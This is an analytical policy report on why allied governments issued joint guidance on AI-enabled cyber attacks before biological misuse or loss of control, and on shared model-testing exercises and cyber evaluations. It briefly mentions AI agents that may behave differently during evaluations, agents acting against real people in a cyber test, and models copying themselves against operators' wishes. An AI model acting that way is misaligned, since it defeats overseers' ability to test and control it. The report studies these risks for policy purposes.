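Allied governments produced detailed joint guidance on cyber security before they did so on biological misuse or loss of control. The main reason is probably that their cyber agencies already worked together and could publish useful advice without telling attackers much that was new. So much of the work came in 2026 probably because of AI-assisted attacks and more capable models. Both explanations are inferences from timing and from comparisons with other risks. Officials have said why they worry about cyber attacks, but have published little about why they acted on them first.

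Six explanations are plausible. If one of them is right, the prediction beside it in the table should hold.

| Explanation | How it would work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agencies | Cyber agencies had secure channels and years of practice at writing joint advice | Cooperation starts among established partners, and risks without such agencies wait |
| Easy testing | Testers can measure cyber ability cheaply and safely, with a clear success or failure | Joint tests and policies on cyber come before those on risks that are harder to test |
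| Observed attacks | Officials respond to harm that has already begun | Joint action follows incidents, whatever the AI risk |
| Shared software | A flaw in one country's systems usually exists in its allies' systems too | Countries that run the same software cooperate |
| Low cost to developers | Better defence helps everyone and does not require AI companies to slow down | Governments agree on measures that companies accept and avoid costly ones |
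| Security politics | Leaders who distrust regulation still support work on national security | Every AI risk that counts as a security threat gets attention, and the others lose it |

### The reasons officials have given

In their June call to action, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave reasons that support three of these explanations. They cited attackers' use of AI, its value for defence, and their own "deep and transparent" partnership, and they described sharing threat information as critical to their collective security. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said it also joined the call because frontier AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale.

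These are documented motives for acting on cyber risk, but not for putting it ahead of other risks. The six people who signed run cyber agencies, and would have written about cyber security whatever their governments thought about biological weapons or unemployment. They were also trying to persuade company boards, so they had reason to choose arguments that executives would find convincing. They do not mention test results, software that all five countries use, or a wish to spare AI developers, so any claim that these influenced the agencies is an inference.

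### Agencies that already worked together

Officials who want to publish joint advice need to know whom to call abroad, how to send a confidential draft and who can approve it. The cyber agencies had settled all this long before frontier models existed, while most AI institutes were founded after 2023. The cyber agencies published their 2023 guidelines within weeks of the Bletchley summit, whereas governments still had no common thresholds two years after promising them at Seoul. Part of this difference in speed comes from the tasks, since writing down established good practice is easier than agreeing on a limit for a new technology.

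Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI companies support. Eighteen days before the Five Eyes statement, he argued in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He was discussing American channels between companies and government, and he had an interest in the conclusion because his organisation runs its own channel. But the same reasoning applies to governments.

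*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that rules on nuclear safety, aviation and food often began in single countries or regions and only later became international. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. By 2023 many countries had a national cyber agency with staff, legal powers and regular contact with companies, but few had anything similar for loss of control over AI.

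However, existing agencies cannot explain the timing. The Five Eyes ministers had the same agencies and secure channels in September 2025 as in 2026, yet their 2025 communiqué did not connect AI with cyber attacks. Some of the work also did not need secure channels. Chile and Nigeria belong to neither the Five Eyes nor the G7, but their agencies endorsed the 2023 guidelines.

Long cooperation made it easier for allied governments to act together on cyber, but it was evidently not enough by itself. These governments also had ways to cooperate on biological weapons. The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, dates from 1985 and includes every Five Eyes and G7 country. Yet no joint guidance on AI and biological misuse comparable to the cyber agencies' guidance is publicly known.

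### How easily governments can test the danger

A cyber test can run entirely on computers, where most of a real attack also takes place, without harming anyone outside the test. Success is easy to recognise, and a successful run typically cost only a few hundred dollars, even on AISI's hardened range.

Testers can also easily ask a model biology questions, but someone who wants to make a virus has to keep cells alive, assemble DNA without errors and recognise when an experiment is going wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of whether AI helps beginners with this practical work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

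The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They worked with a modified virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, which contained a gene that makes the cells glow green.

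Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, which fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also reached more of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

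The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 successes, but there were only 5 without AI and 4 with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one project. Newer models, or people better trained to use them, might do better.

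Reaching this uncertain answer took about 22,600 hours of participants' time (153 people at an average of 37 sessions), while a cyber range can produce a clear result in a day. The comparison is not entirely fair, because testing how much AI helps human hackers would also take a lot of people and time. But AI agents can carry out a cyber attack themselves, so testers can learn much of what they need without recruiting anyone.

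Ease of testing does not explain well why allied governments acted together on cyber first. They issued their first joint cyber guidance a year before the British and American institutes jointly tested AI for biological and cyber abilities in November 2024, so they did not need those test results to cooperate.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that testing a model's offensive cyber ability may also require sharing sensitive information. To estimate the danger to a country's power grid, for instance, foreign partners might need to know how the grid's computers are set up and where they are weak. Allies that already exchange secrets have less to fear from this than the United States and China do, but even allies may not want to reveal every weakness.

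Bucknall and colleagues found shared protocols and best practices more suitable for cooperation than joint evaluations. Governments can put existing knowledge into a common document without revealing their secrets to one another. This finding fits the record on cyber, where guidance came first, but it does not explain why governments wrote no similar guidance on biology.

### Why biological warnings are harder to publish

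A public warning about a software flaw may help attackers for a while, but it becomes less useful to them as more people install the patch. A detailed warning about how AI could help someone make a pathogen may remain useful to attackers for years, because vaccines and treatments take much longer than patches to develop and distribute.

Officials therefore have reason to keep such details within a small group. Bucknall and colleagues list tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities among the areas where cooperation could leak information important to national security. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in their trial, but an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security still assessed the risks of publication before authorising it.

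Cyber advice also has a wider audience. Nearly every organisation uses computers, so a cyber agency has to publish its advice to reach the dentists, schools and water companies that should act on it. Meserole told Congress that small operators in sectors such as water and healthcare would be especially exposed as AI made it worthwhile to attack them. Far fewer organisations handle dangerous pathogens or make DNA to order, and governments can contact many of them privately.

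These differences could explain the gap in public guidance even if governments regard both dangers as equally serious. They also mean that the gap in cooperation may be smaller than it appears, because allied governments may have worked together on AI and biology in secret. If so, cyber came first only in the work they were willing to publish. There is no public evidence of how much secret work exists.

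### Attacks that had already happened

Officials can more easily justify spending money on a danger that has already hurt someone. By the June statement, they had several examples. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in stages of attacks from finding targets to stealing data. One attacker had built malicious software that used a general-purpose AI model to write parts of its code while running. Less skilled criminals were using AI to write ransomware and selling it.

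The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The Five Eyes ministers said nothing about AI-enabled attacks in September 2025, two months before Anthropic reported its espionage case. The joint texts on such attacks followed in 2026. Children's safety online also supports the explanation, because offenders were already using AI to make abuse images when G7 ministers adopted their principles on the subject, so governments could again point to victims rather than a forecast.

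Observed harm can explain the urgency of 2026 better than it explains why cooperation began. When the guidelines were published in November 2023, there was little public evidence of serious attacks with frontier models. Governments also kept biological and chemical weapons on their lists of AI dangers without waiting for an AI-assisted attack.

An alternative explanation for that urgency is that AI models had become more capable. Meserole argued that the best models' cyber abilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the top score on a widely used software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. If officials had responded only to the trend, they could have issued their warning earlier.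 It probably took a model as prominent as Mythos, or actual attacks, to get ministers' attention, but the public record does not show which mattered more.

### Why governments disagree about loss of control

There is no agreed way to estimate how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. Surveys cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) found that substantial minorities of AI researchers give a meaningful probability to extremely bad outcomes from AI, including human extinction. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check them against past cases.

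The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about how likely one is. If the chance were the same every year, five years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance anywhere from zero to 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The chance probably changes from year to year, because each year's models are more capable and people use them in new ways.

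Tests help less with the risk of losing control of a model than with the risk of cyber attacks. Testers can find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer. It is much harder to find out whether it would do so against its operators' wishes in ordinary use, because AI agents may behave differently during evaluations, as the Five Eyes agencies warned in May. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or the test may not have reproduced the conditions in which it would misbehave. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, describes AI's effects in general as harder to measure and predict than climate change, and more entangled in national strategic interests.

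Governments that disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can reasonably want very different policies. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage and a measure that prevents it costs 10, the measure is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that puts the probability at 5% should accept the measure, while one that puts it at 0.1% should refuse. They can recommend patching software without settling that disagreement, because patching protects against ordinary criminals even if AI turns out to add little to the threat.

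That advantage helps explain why allied governments acted together on cyber before loss of control. But the two risks have begun to overlap. AI agents have already acted against real people during a cyber test, and the G7 presidency covered both risks in its October statement. Real incidents may make it easier for governments to discuss the danger without first agreeing on how likely the worst outcome is.

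### Software in common

Banks, hospitals and ministries in allied countries use many of the same operating systems, databases and network devices, so a flaw that attackers discover in one country can soon be useful in the others. In 2024, a team in a DARPA contest used an AI system to find and patch a flaw in SQLite, a database used in many phones and programs. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used AI to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and Google reported that its AI agent had found about 20 vulnerabilities. Meserole cited all three cases to show that AI's ability to find flaws was not new. The flaws could also affect users in many countries at once.

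Blomquist and colleagues call a problem "weakest link" when everyone's safety depends on the least protected participant. Their example is disease control, because an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. Software security is partly like this. A vendor's patch can protect customers everywhere, but an organisation that does not install it can give intruders a route to its partners. Allies therefore benefit from one another's repairs as well as their own.

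Shared software gives governments a good reason to cooperate, but it does not explain their choice of partners. Chinese companies use much of the same open-source software, yet China was not among the countries that endorsed the 2023 guidelines, so trust must also have affected who took part. Nor does dependence on one another fully explain why cyber came first. An infectious disease can spread to people in every country, so if such dependence were enough, governments should have been at least as quick to publish joint guidance on biological misuse.

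The cyber agencies' work on lists of software components is consistent with concern about shared suppliers. But the published texts do not give common software as the reason for acting on cyber before other AI risks, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

### Sharing a warning and slowing development

Some forms of cooperation are worthwhile for a government even if nobody else joins in, while others are worthwhile only if everyone takes part. Suppose an action by one country costs it *c* and brings a benefit of *b* to each of *n* countries, including itself. The country gains from acting alone if *b* is greater than *c*, and the group as a whole gains if *nb* is greater than *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, each country does best by leaving the action to others, even though all would be better off if all acted.

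| Action by one of five countries | Cost to that country (*c*) | Benefit to each country (*b*) | Net result if it acts alone | Net result for each if all five act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a warning | 1 | 3 | +2 | +14 |
| Slow AI development | 10 | 3 | −7 | +5 |

These invented numbers illustrate why warnings are easier to agree on. A country that tells its allies about an attack gives up a little staff time and gets better protection for the foreign suppliers and services it uses. A country that slows its AI companies may lose sales, investment and military advantages to countries that do not. Even if all five agreed to slow down, each could do better by breaking the agreement while the other four kept it. It would avoid a loss of 10 and give up only 3 in safety, for a net result of 12 instead of 5.

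Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar problem between states, which may hesitate to invest in safety when they fear that competitors will invest in offensive AI or economic advantages instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies likewise cannot credibly promise to keep up their safety standards without outside enforcement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes information exchange and incident reporting among the measures that may help, provided that they cover the organisations and activities that create the danger.

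Cooperation on secret threat intelligence is also easier to sustain, because the countries sharing it have more reason to contribute. The Five Eyes can limit the intelligence to members, and could share less with a partner that took information but never contributed any. Economists call something a club good if people can share it without using it up but can also exclude outsiders. Safety from a global catastrophe is not a club good, because a country that did nothing to prevent the catastrophe would benefit too.

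However, an intelligence service that issues a warning may reveal how it learned of an attack, or lose the use of a flaw it wanted to exploit itself. Companies may also worry that sharing security information breaks the law, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what they can exchange under antitrust and export control rules. The argument works when these risks are small compared with the benefit, as they often are for general advice.

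*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the other half of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper argues that racing to build it is dangerous even for the winner, so leading countries have a strong incentive to cooperate once they understand the risks. In the example, if a country gained 12 rather than 3 by slowing its own development, it would make sense to slow down even if no other country did. Whether slowing is a sacrifice therefore depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks advanced AI is, and governments disagree about that danger in the case of loss of control.

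The collective-action argument explains what governments agreed on better than it explains why they chose cyber risk. If secrecy were not a problem, they could in principle share a warning about biological misuse as easily as one about ransomware. The argument does closely fit what happened within cyber security, where the Five Eyes governments agreed on advice but not on criteria for scrutiny that could have delayed a model's release.

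### How little cyber cooperation asks of developers

AI companies can profit from better cyber defence by selling their models to defenders. Meserole testified for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He recommended using AI for defence, strengthening existing channels for information and building on current security standards. None of these would require a company to stop training a more powerful model. The June call to action also made no separate demands on developers.

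Documents show that the agencies saw benefits for defence. There is no public document in which the agencies say they chose cyber because AI companies would not object, and some evidence points against this explanation. Governments asked technology companies for changes in both the 2023 guidelines and the G7's principles on children's safety, although both texts were voluntary.

The burden of cyber cooperation falls mostly on organisations other than frontier AI companies. A hospital has to test and install patches faster, and a manufacturer may have to replace machines that no longer get updates. These costs can be high, but they are spread over many organisations, most of which would benefit from better security anyway. A limit on training frontier models would affect a few large companies much more heavily and give them a strong reason to resist.

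However, advice to defenders may not be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that preventing AI-enabled cyber attacks requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement. If a model repeatedly helped criminals, governments might have to restrict it or punish its developer. Cooperating on such measures would demand more of governments than anything in the June statement, and could meet the same resistance as limits meant to prevent loss of control.

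### The politics of security

In 2025 Britain moved from AI "safety" to "security", and the United States made a similar change, which made cyber risk politically easier to work on. The American preference is documented in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's list of risks for the renamed institute, which put cyber security first. His instructions left room for joint work on cyberattacks but made broad regulation of AI companies unlikely.

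Blomquist and colleagues observed that a national security framing can attract attention and money to AI safety, but may narrow the range of risks governments consider and make international collaboration harder. Later events partly support this, since security agencies published joint cyber advice while Lutnick's list left out loss of control. Among close allies, though, the emphasis on security does not seem to have stopped collaboration, and may have helped it by giving intelligence agencies a larger role.

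Competition could have encouraged the change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that collected and compared the judgements of 272 experts, includes a comment from one anonymous participant who thought that competitive dynamics could shift the priorities of an institute such as CAISI. This is one expert's view and not evidence of what American officials intended.

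Security politics can explain why governments said less about bias, or about loss of control, after 2025. It does much less to explain why cyber moved ahead of biology, because biological weapons are also a national security issue and Lutnick's list included biosecurity. A change in 2025 also cannot have caused the joint guidance of November 2023. And the security label is flexible, since governments could call an AI system that escapes human control a security threat as easily as a safety problem. The G7's October discussion took place under the heading of AI security.

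### Why remedies for job losses are mostly domestic

A warning from an ally can help a company stop a hacker, but it does little for an accountant whose employer has replaced her with AI. She may need unemployment benefits, retraining or help moving to another town. These depend on national taxes, schools and employment law, and sometimes on local government. Her country can provide them even if no other country does, and its allies gain little security when she finds a new job.

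Countries also disagree about how much the state should protect workers. Dasdan cites a 2005 study by Alesina and colleagues, which found that labour market regulation explains most of the difference in working hours between the United States and Europe. If so, wealthy allies have long chosen different solutions to similar economic problems. Dasdan's paper is preliminary and was written by a consultant with AI assistance. It is only indirect evidence about the politics of AI and jobs, because it deals mainly with working hours rather than layoffs caused by AI.

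Some labour problems do cross borders. If one country made its companies use AI to shorten the working week without cutting pay, those companies could lose customers to foreign rivals that used it to produce more. Dasdan argues that competition keeps workers from getting the full benefit of higher productivity, because a company that holds back on output alone falls behind. Countries could respond together, as EU members do with their common limits on working time, and the International Labour Organization has set labour standards since 1919. But such rules require long negotiations between governments, employers and unions, while cyber agencies can publish advice without those negotiations.

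### Explanations that the evidence cannot separate

Ease of testing and observed attacks are hard to separate as reasons for acting on cyber first, because both follow from the fact that cyber attacks take place on computers. AI agents can act there without physical help from people, so testers can quickly measure their abilities and criminals can quickly use them. In late 2025 and 2026, models improved while governments and companies reported more AI-assisted attacks, so an official who became worried then could have been responding to test results, actual attacks or both.

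The explanations based on low cost to developers and on security politics also predict much the same behaviour. A government that wants to avoid regulation and one that wants to please AI companies would both publish voluntary advice on defence. A proposal that was costly to developers, such as a joint rule delaying any model above a certain cyber score, would help to separate the two motives. Governments might accept the delay if security were their main concern, but would probably reject it if sparing developers mattered more. The Sydney ministers did not adopt criteria for extra scrutiny, which is slight evidence that sparing developers mattered more, but they may just have needed more time.

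The explanations based on existing agencies and shared software also overlap, because the countries that trust one another most also trade heavily and buy from many of the same suppliers. China's absence from the 2023 guidelines suggests that shared software without trust is not enough for joint action. To test whether trust is enough without shared software, researchers would need allies that trust one another but have little software in common, and hardly any wealthy countries fit that description.

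The most useful new evidence would come from how allied governments respond to a case of biological misuse. If an AI-assisted biological attack came to light and they published detailed joint guidance within weeks, that would suggest the main reason for their earlier silence on biological risk was the lack of observed attacks. If they still kept their advice private, the danger of spreading harmful knowledge would be the better explanation.

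## What assessment work do allied governments share?

Allied governments share methods for testing AI models more openly than they share conclusions about which models are dangerous. The International Network has published three joint testing exercises, two of them with cyber tasks, and their main purpose was to learn how to get comparable results. The British and American institutes have also assessed particular models together, including two before their release in late 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each government still produces its own threat assessments, at least the ones made public.

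Governments use the word "joint" for different arrangements. Two institutes may run the same tasks on the same model, which lets them check each other's results, or divide the tasks, which saves time but produces only one result per task. Governments may also exchange studies they completed separately, as the Five Eyes ministers did with the lessons of their national tabletop exercises.

### The International Network

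The International Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country that is not a member. Germany and Italy are the only G7 countries without their own seats, though the EU has one.

The members dropped the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" at talks in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's name change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. But the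 network's joint exercises had dealt mainly with testing methods from the start, so the new name fits that work at least as well as the old one did.

### How one model can get different scores

In a pilot exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. It scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. After exchanging their code and records of the model's answers, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different rules to extract its final answers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Once they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

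An error in a testing program can look like a weakness in the model. If the program cuts off the reasoning before the model reaches its answer, or looks for the answer in the wrong place, it marks a correct solution as a failure.

The teams also deliberately gave the model different instructions in a reading test. On a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, the model scored 82.7% in the American test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in the British one. The Americans had told the model to reason before answering and had spent more time improving their instructions.

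How an institute should test a model depends on what a government wants to know. The institute should give the model ordinary instructions to find out how well it serves ordinary users, but it has to work as hard as a determined attacker would to find out how much that attacker could get from the model. An institute that makes too little effort in a cyber test could report that a model is less dangerous than it is.

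### The first joint cyber tasks

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes added cyber tasks in its second exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025. Britain led this part and ran the tests on Mistral Large, an open-weight model from a French company, according to the network's report (2025). The tasks came from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and from 13,000 prompts that the French institute had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated tasks so the network could check whether the language of the instructions affected the model's cyber abilities.

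Britain ran the Cybench tasks ten times each in English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also ran the French prompts ten times each, for a total of 130,000. The members agreed on the instructions and settings before testing began, and they all used Inspect, a testing program the British institute had written, so they could examine the same records. This saved them from reconciling different methods afterwards, as they had to in the pilot. The network's report describes these lessons but gives no success rates for the cyber tasks.

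### The exercise on AI agents

The network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber security. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the cyber tests, which went roughly as follows:

1. The institutes used two public sets of tasks: Cybench and the 79 challenges of Intercode, which proved much easier.
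2. They tested two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F.
3. They agreed on standard settings, with ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and programs.
4. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the models with these settings, then changed one setting at a time.
5. They measured how often each model solved the tasks, and combined the results in a statistical model that AISI had developed.
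6. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and South Korea examined the records to find out why attempts had failed.

The American institute did not take part in this exercise, although the testers used its version of Cybench.

The choice of tasks made far more difference than the choice of model. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. For either model, a government that saw only the Intercode results would estimate a success rate at least six times as high as a government that saw only the Cybench results.

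The changes in settings mostly had small effects:

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random | Lower for one model, little change for the other |
| Token limit raised from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Different instructions | No significant effect in the combined analysis |
| One tool removed | No significant effect in the combined analysis, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing |
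| Ten attempts at each task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

Temperature matters because two testers may leave it at different values without thinking about it. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, even though the model tried more than twice as many different actions. Model F changed less, possibly because its other settings already limited how varied its output could be. The report's list of key findings appears to swap the two models, since the detailed results all show that Model E was more sensitive. A tester who relied on that list could adjust the wrong model. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the apparent mistake.

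Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that a person could open in a web browser. An institute that ran the same task with a working connection might have got a better result from the same model.

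Testers can also disagree because of chance. On about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two institutes that tried each of these tasks only once could easily have reported different results without either making a mistake.

The exercise is better evidence about how to test AI than about how dangerous AI is. For example, its finding on token limits came from two models that used the extra tokens unproductively. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might benefit from a higher limit, and AISI's later time horizon tests supported the warning.

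Capture-the-flag tasks were easier to score than the tests on fraud and leaks, where testers had to judge whether an agent had behaved safely rather than whether it had found a flag. Two other AI models also judged the agents' behaviour, but they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. UK AISI concluded that such models cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

### How the members divide the work

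A member can contribute a lot to a joint exercise without being able to repeat it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published role of every member in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them on its platform.

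Canada, a wealthy country, also has no recorded model runs, so money alone does not explain the division of work. It translated material and analysed results. The published reports may leave out some of the work, and they do not show whether Canada chose this role. But taking part in these exercises would not by itself have given Canada or Kenya the means to check a worrying result quickly.

The Five Eyes countries also contributed unequally to the cyber work. Britain led it in both exercises. Australia ran its own cyber tests in the exercise on agents, and Canada analysed results. The United States contributed to the analysis in February 2025 but was absent that July. The five countries therefore do not all test models together through the network, and Britain and Canada have since made a separate plan for coordinated tests.

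Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents. None of the three exercises checked a frontier model's safety before its release. The network used only open-weight models in the cyber tests, so members did not need a company's permission.

### Agreeing on how to report results

In 2026 the network focused more on written standards. Members agreed that evaluators should define the purpose of a test before running it, explain their methods and uncertainties, and check the records for faults. The pilot's mathematics scores show why checking the records is useful. Members also agreed that evaluators should write their main findings so that officials without technical training can understand them.

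The network completed its first best practice document when members met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document gives outside organisations that test AI models guidance on how to choose suitable tasks, keep results comparable, get the best relevant performance from a model, and keep records that help find errors. It does not set a level of cyber ability that governments should consider dangerous. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

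Members have found it harder to agree on how much evaluators should reveal. In a paper linked to the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute supported openness about a test's purpose and methods but favoured withholding sensitive details, including some cyber tasks and techniques for getting past safeguards. Attackers could misuse these details. Developers might also end up training a new model on published tasks, and the model could then score well because it had seen the answers.

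However, outsiders cannot fully check a result if they cannot see the tasks. Sharing the tasks privately with other governments' institutes would partly solve this, since a second team could repeat the test while the tasks stayed out of public view. This would work only between governments that trust one another to keep the tasks secret.

### American and British tests before release

The American and British institutes published two joint evaluations in late 2024, first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. The evaluations remain useful because both institutes reported cyber results. Each company received the findings before it released its model.

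The US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The US institute used 40 public cyber challenges, and the UK institute used 47, of which 32 were private. The UK institute published results for the challenges at "apprentice" level, which is below expert. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the same arrangement.

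| Model | American test: new model | American test: best older model | British test: new model | British test: best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The two institutes disagreed both times about whether the new model was better than the best older one. The disagreement over Claude may mean very little, since the scores of 32.5% and 35% are 13 and 14 out of 40 challenges. The o1 model solved 18 of the American challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. An institute whose tasks included less cryptography might not have noticed this advantage.

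The British results also changed between two evaluations of the same models. In the first, the upgraded Claude scored 36% on the apprentice tasks and none of the three comparison models scored above 29%. A month later, when the testers compared o1 with those four models, the best of the four scored 46%. The testers had meanwhile changed the software around the models because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools. The new software may have helped an older model too, or the difference may have come partly from chance or from changes to the tasks.

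Both evaluations were done in limited time, and NIST called their findings preliminary. They were joint in that two governments tested the same model and published their findings together. But the institutes ran different cyber tasks, so neither confirmed the other's numbers.

Experts from the NSA and CISA helped the American institute with the cyber tests in the o1 evaluation, about 18 months before the executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a central role in model testing. Britain published its cyber results from both evaluations but withheld its biology findings. This is direct evidence that at least one government was more willing to publish about cyber than about biology.

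### Work in 2025 and the test of Kimi K3

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks for its user. This national project was the best documented American work with a developer that year. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access so that it could learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. They tested whether an intruder could take advantage of someone's AI agent, which is a different problem from how well a model can break into other computers. No joint American and British evaluation from 2025 with cyber results like those of late 2024 appears to be public.

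The two institutes published a joint cyber evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, had released it a week earlier and planned to make it open-weight by 27 July.

They tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model had to get as far as it could towards a working exploit. They also ran it on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, with the usual limit of 100 million tokens.

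| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser exploits | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any program | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap is largest for the most serious kind of exploit, in which a model runs its own program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never did this in these tasks. Such an exploit may let the model steal files or install ransomware, while one that only crashes a browser may be just a nuisance.

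The model completed the "The Last Ones" range once in ten attempts. The 95% interval for its true success rate is about 2% to 40%, using the Wilson formula applied earlier to AISI's results. NIST concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The range had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a way through.

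The institutes tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference between what the American models and Kimi K3 will do for an ordinary criminal could therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability only on the browser tasks. Still, the assessment was closer to a shared judgement than the evaluations of 2024, because the two governments published one set of results and one conclusion. It is easier for two governments to agree to publish such a conclusion about a Chinese model, because neither has to criticise a company at home.

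### National threat assessments

The British NCSC's 2025 assessment covers the period to 2027. Besides the warning about critical systems described earlier, it judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would still need to take part.

The public evidence is reasonably consistent with that judgement. In the espionage case Anthropic reported in November 2025, people still made the important decisions, and the models that solved AISI's hardened range in December 2026 faced no defenders. But the range result makes the judgement less reassuring than it was in 2025. An attack of this kind could also have already happened without becoming public.

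Canada and Australia have reached similar conclusions about AI in their broader assessments of cyber threats. In its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* (2024), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that AI was lowering the skill attackers need and increasing the quality and scale of their work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024-25* (2025) said that AI almost certainly lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

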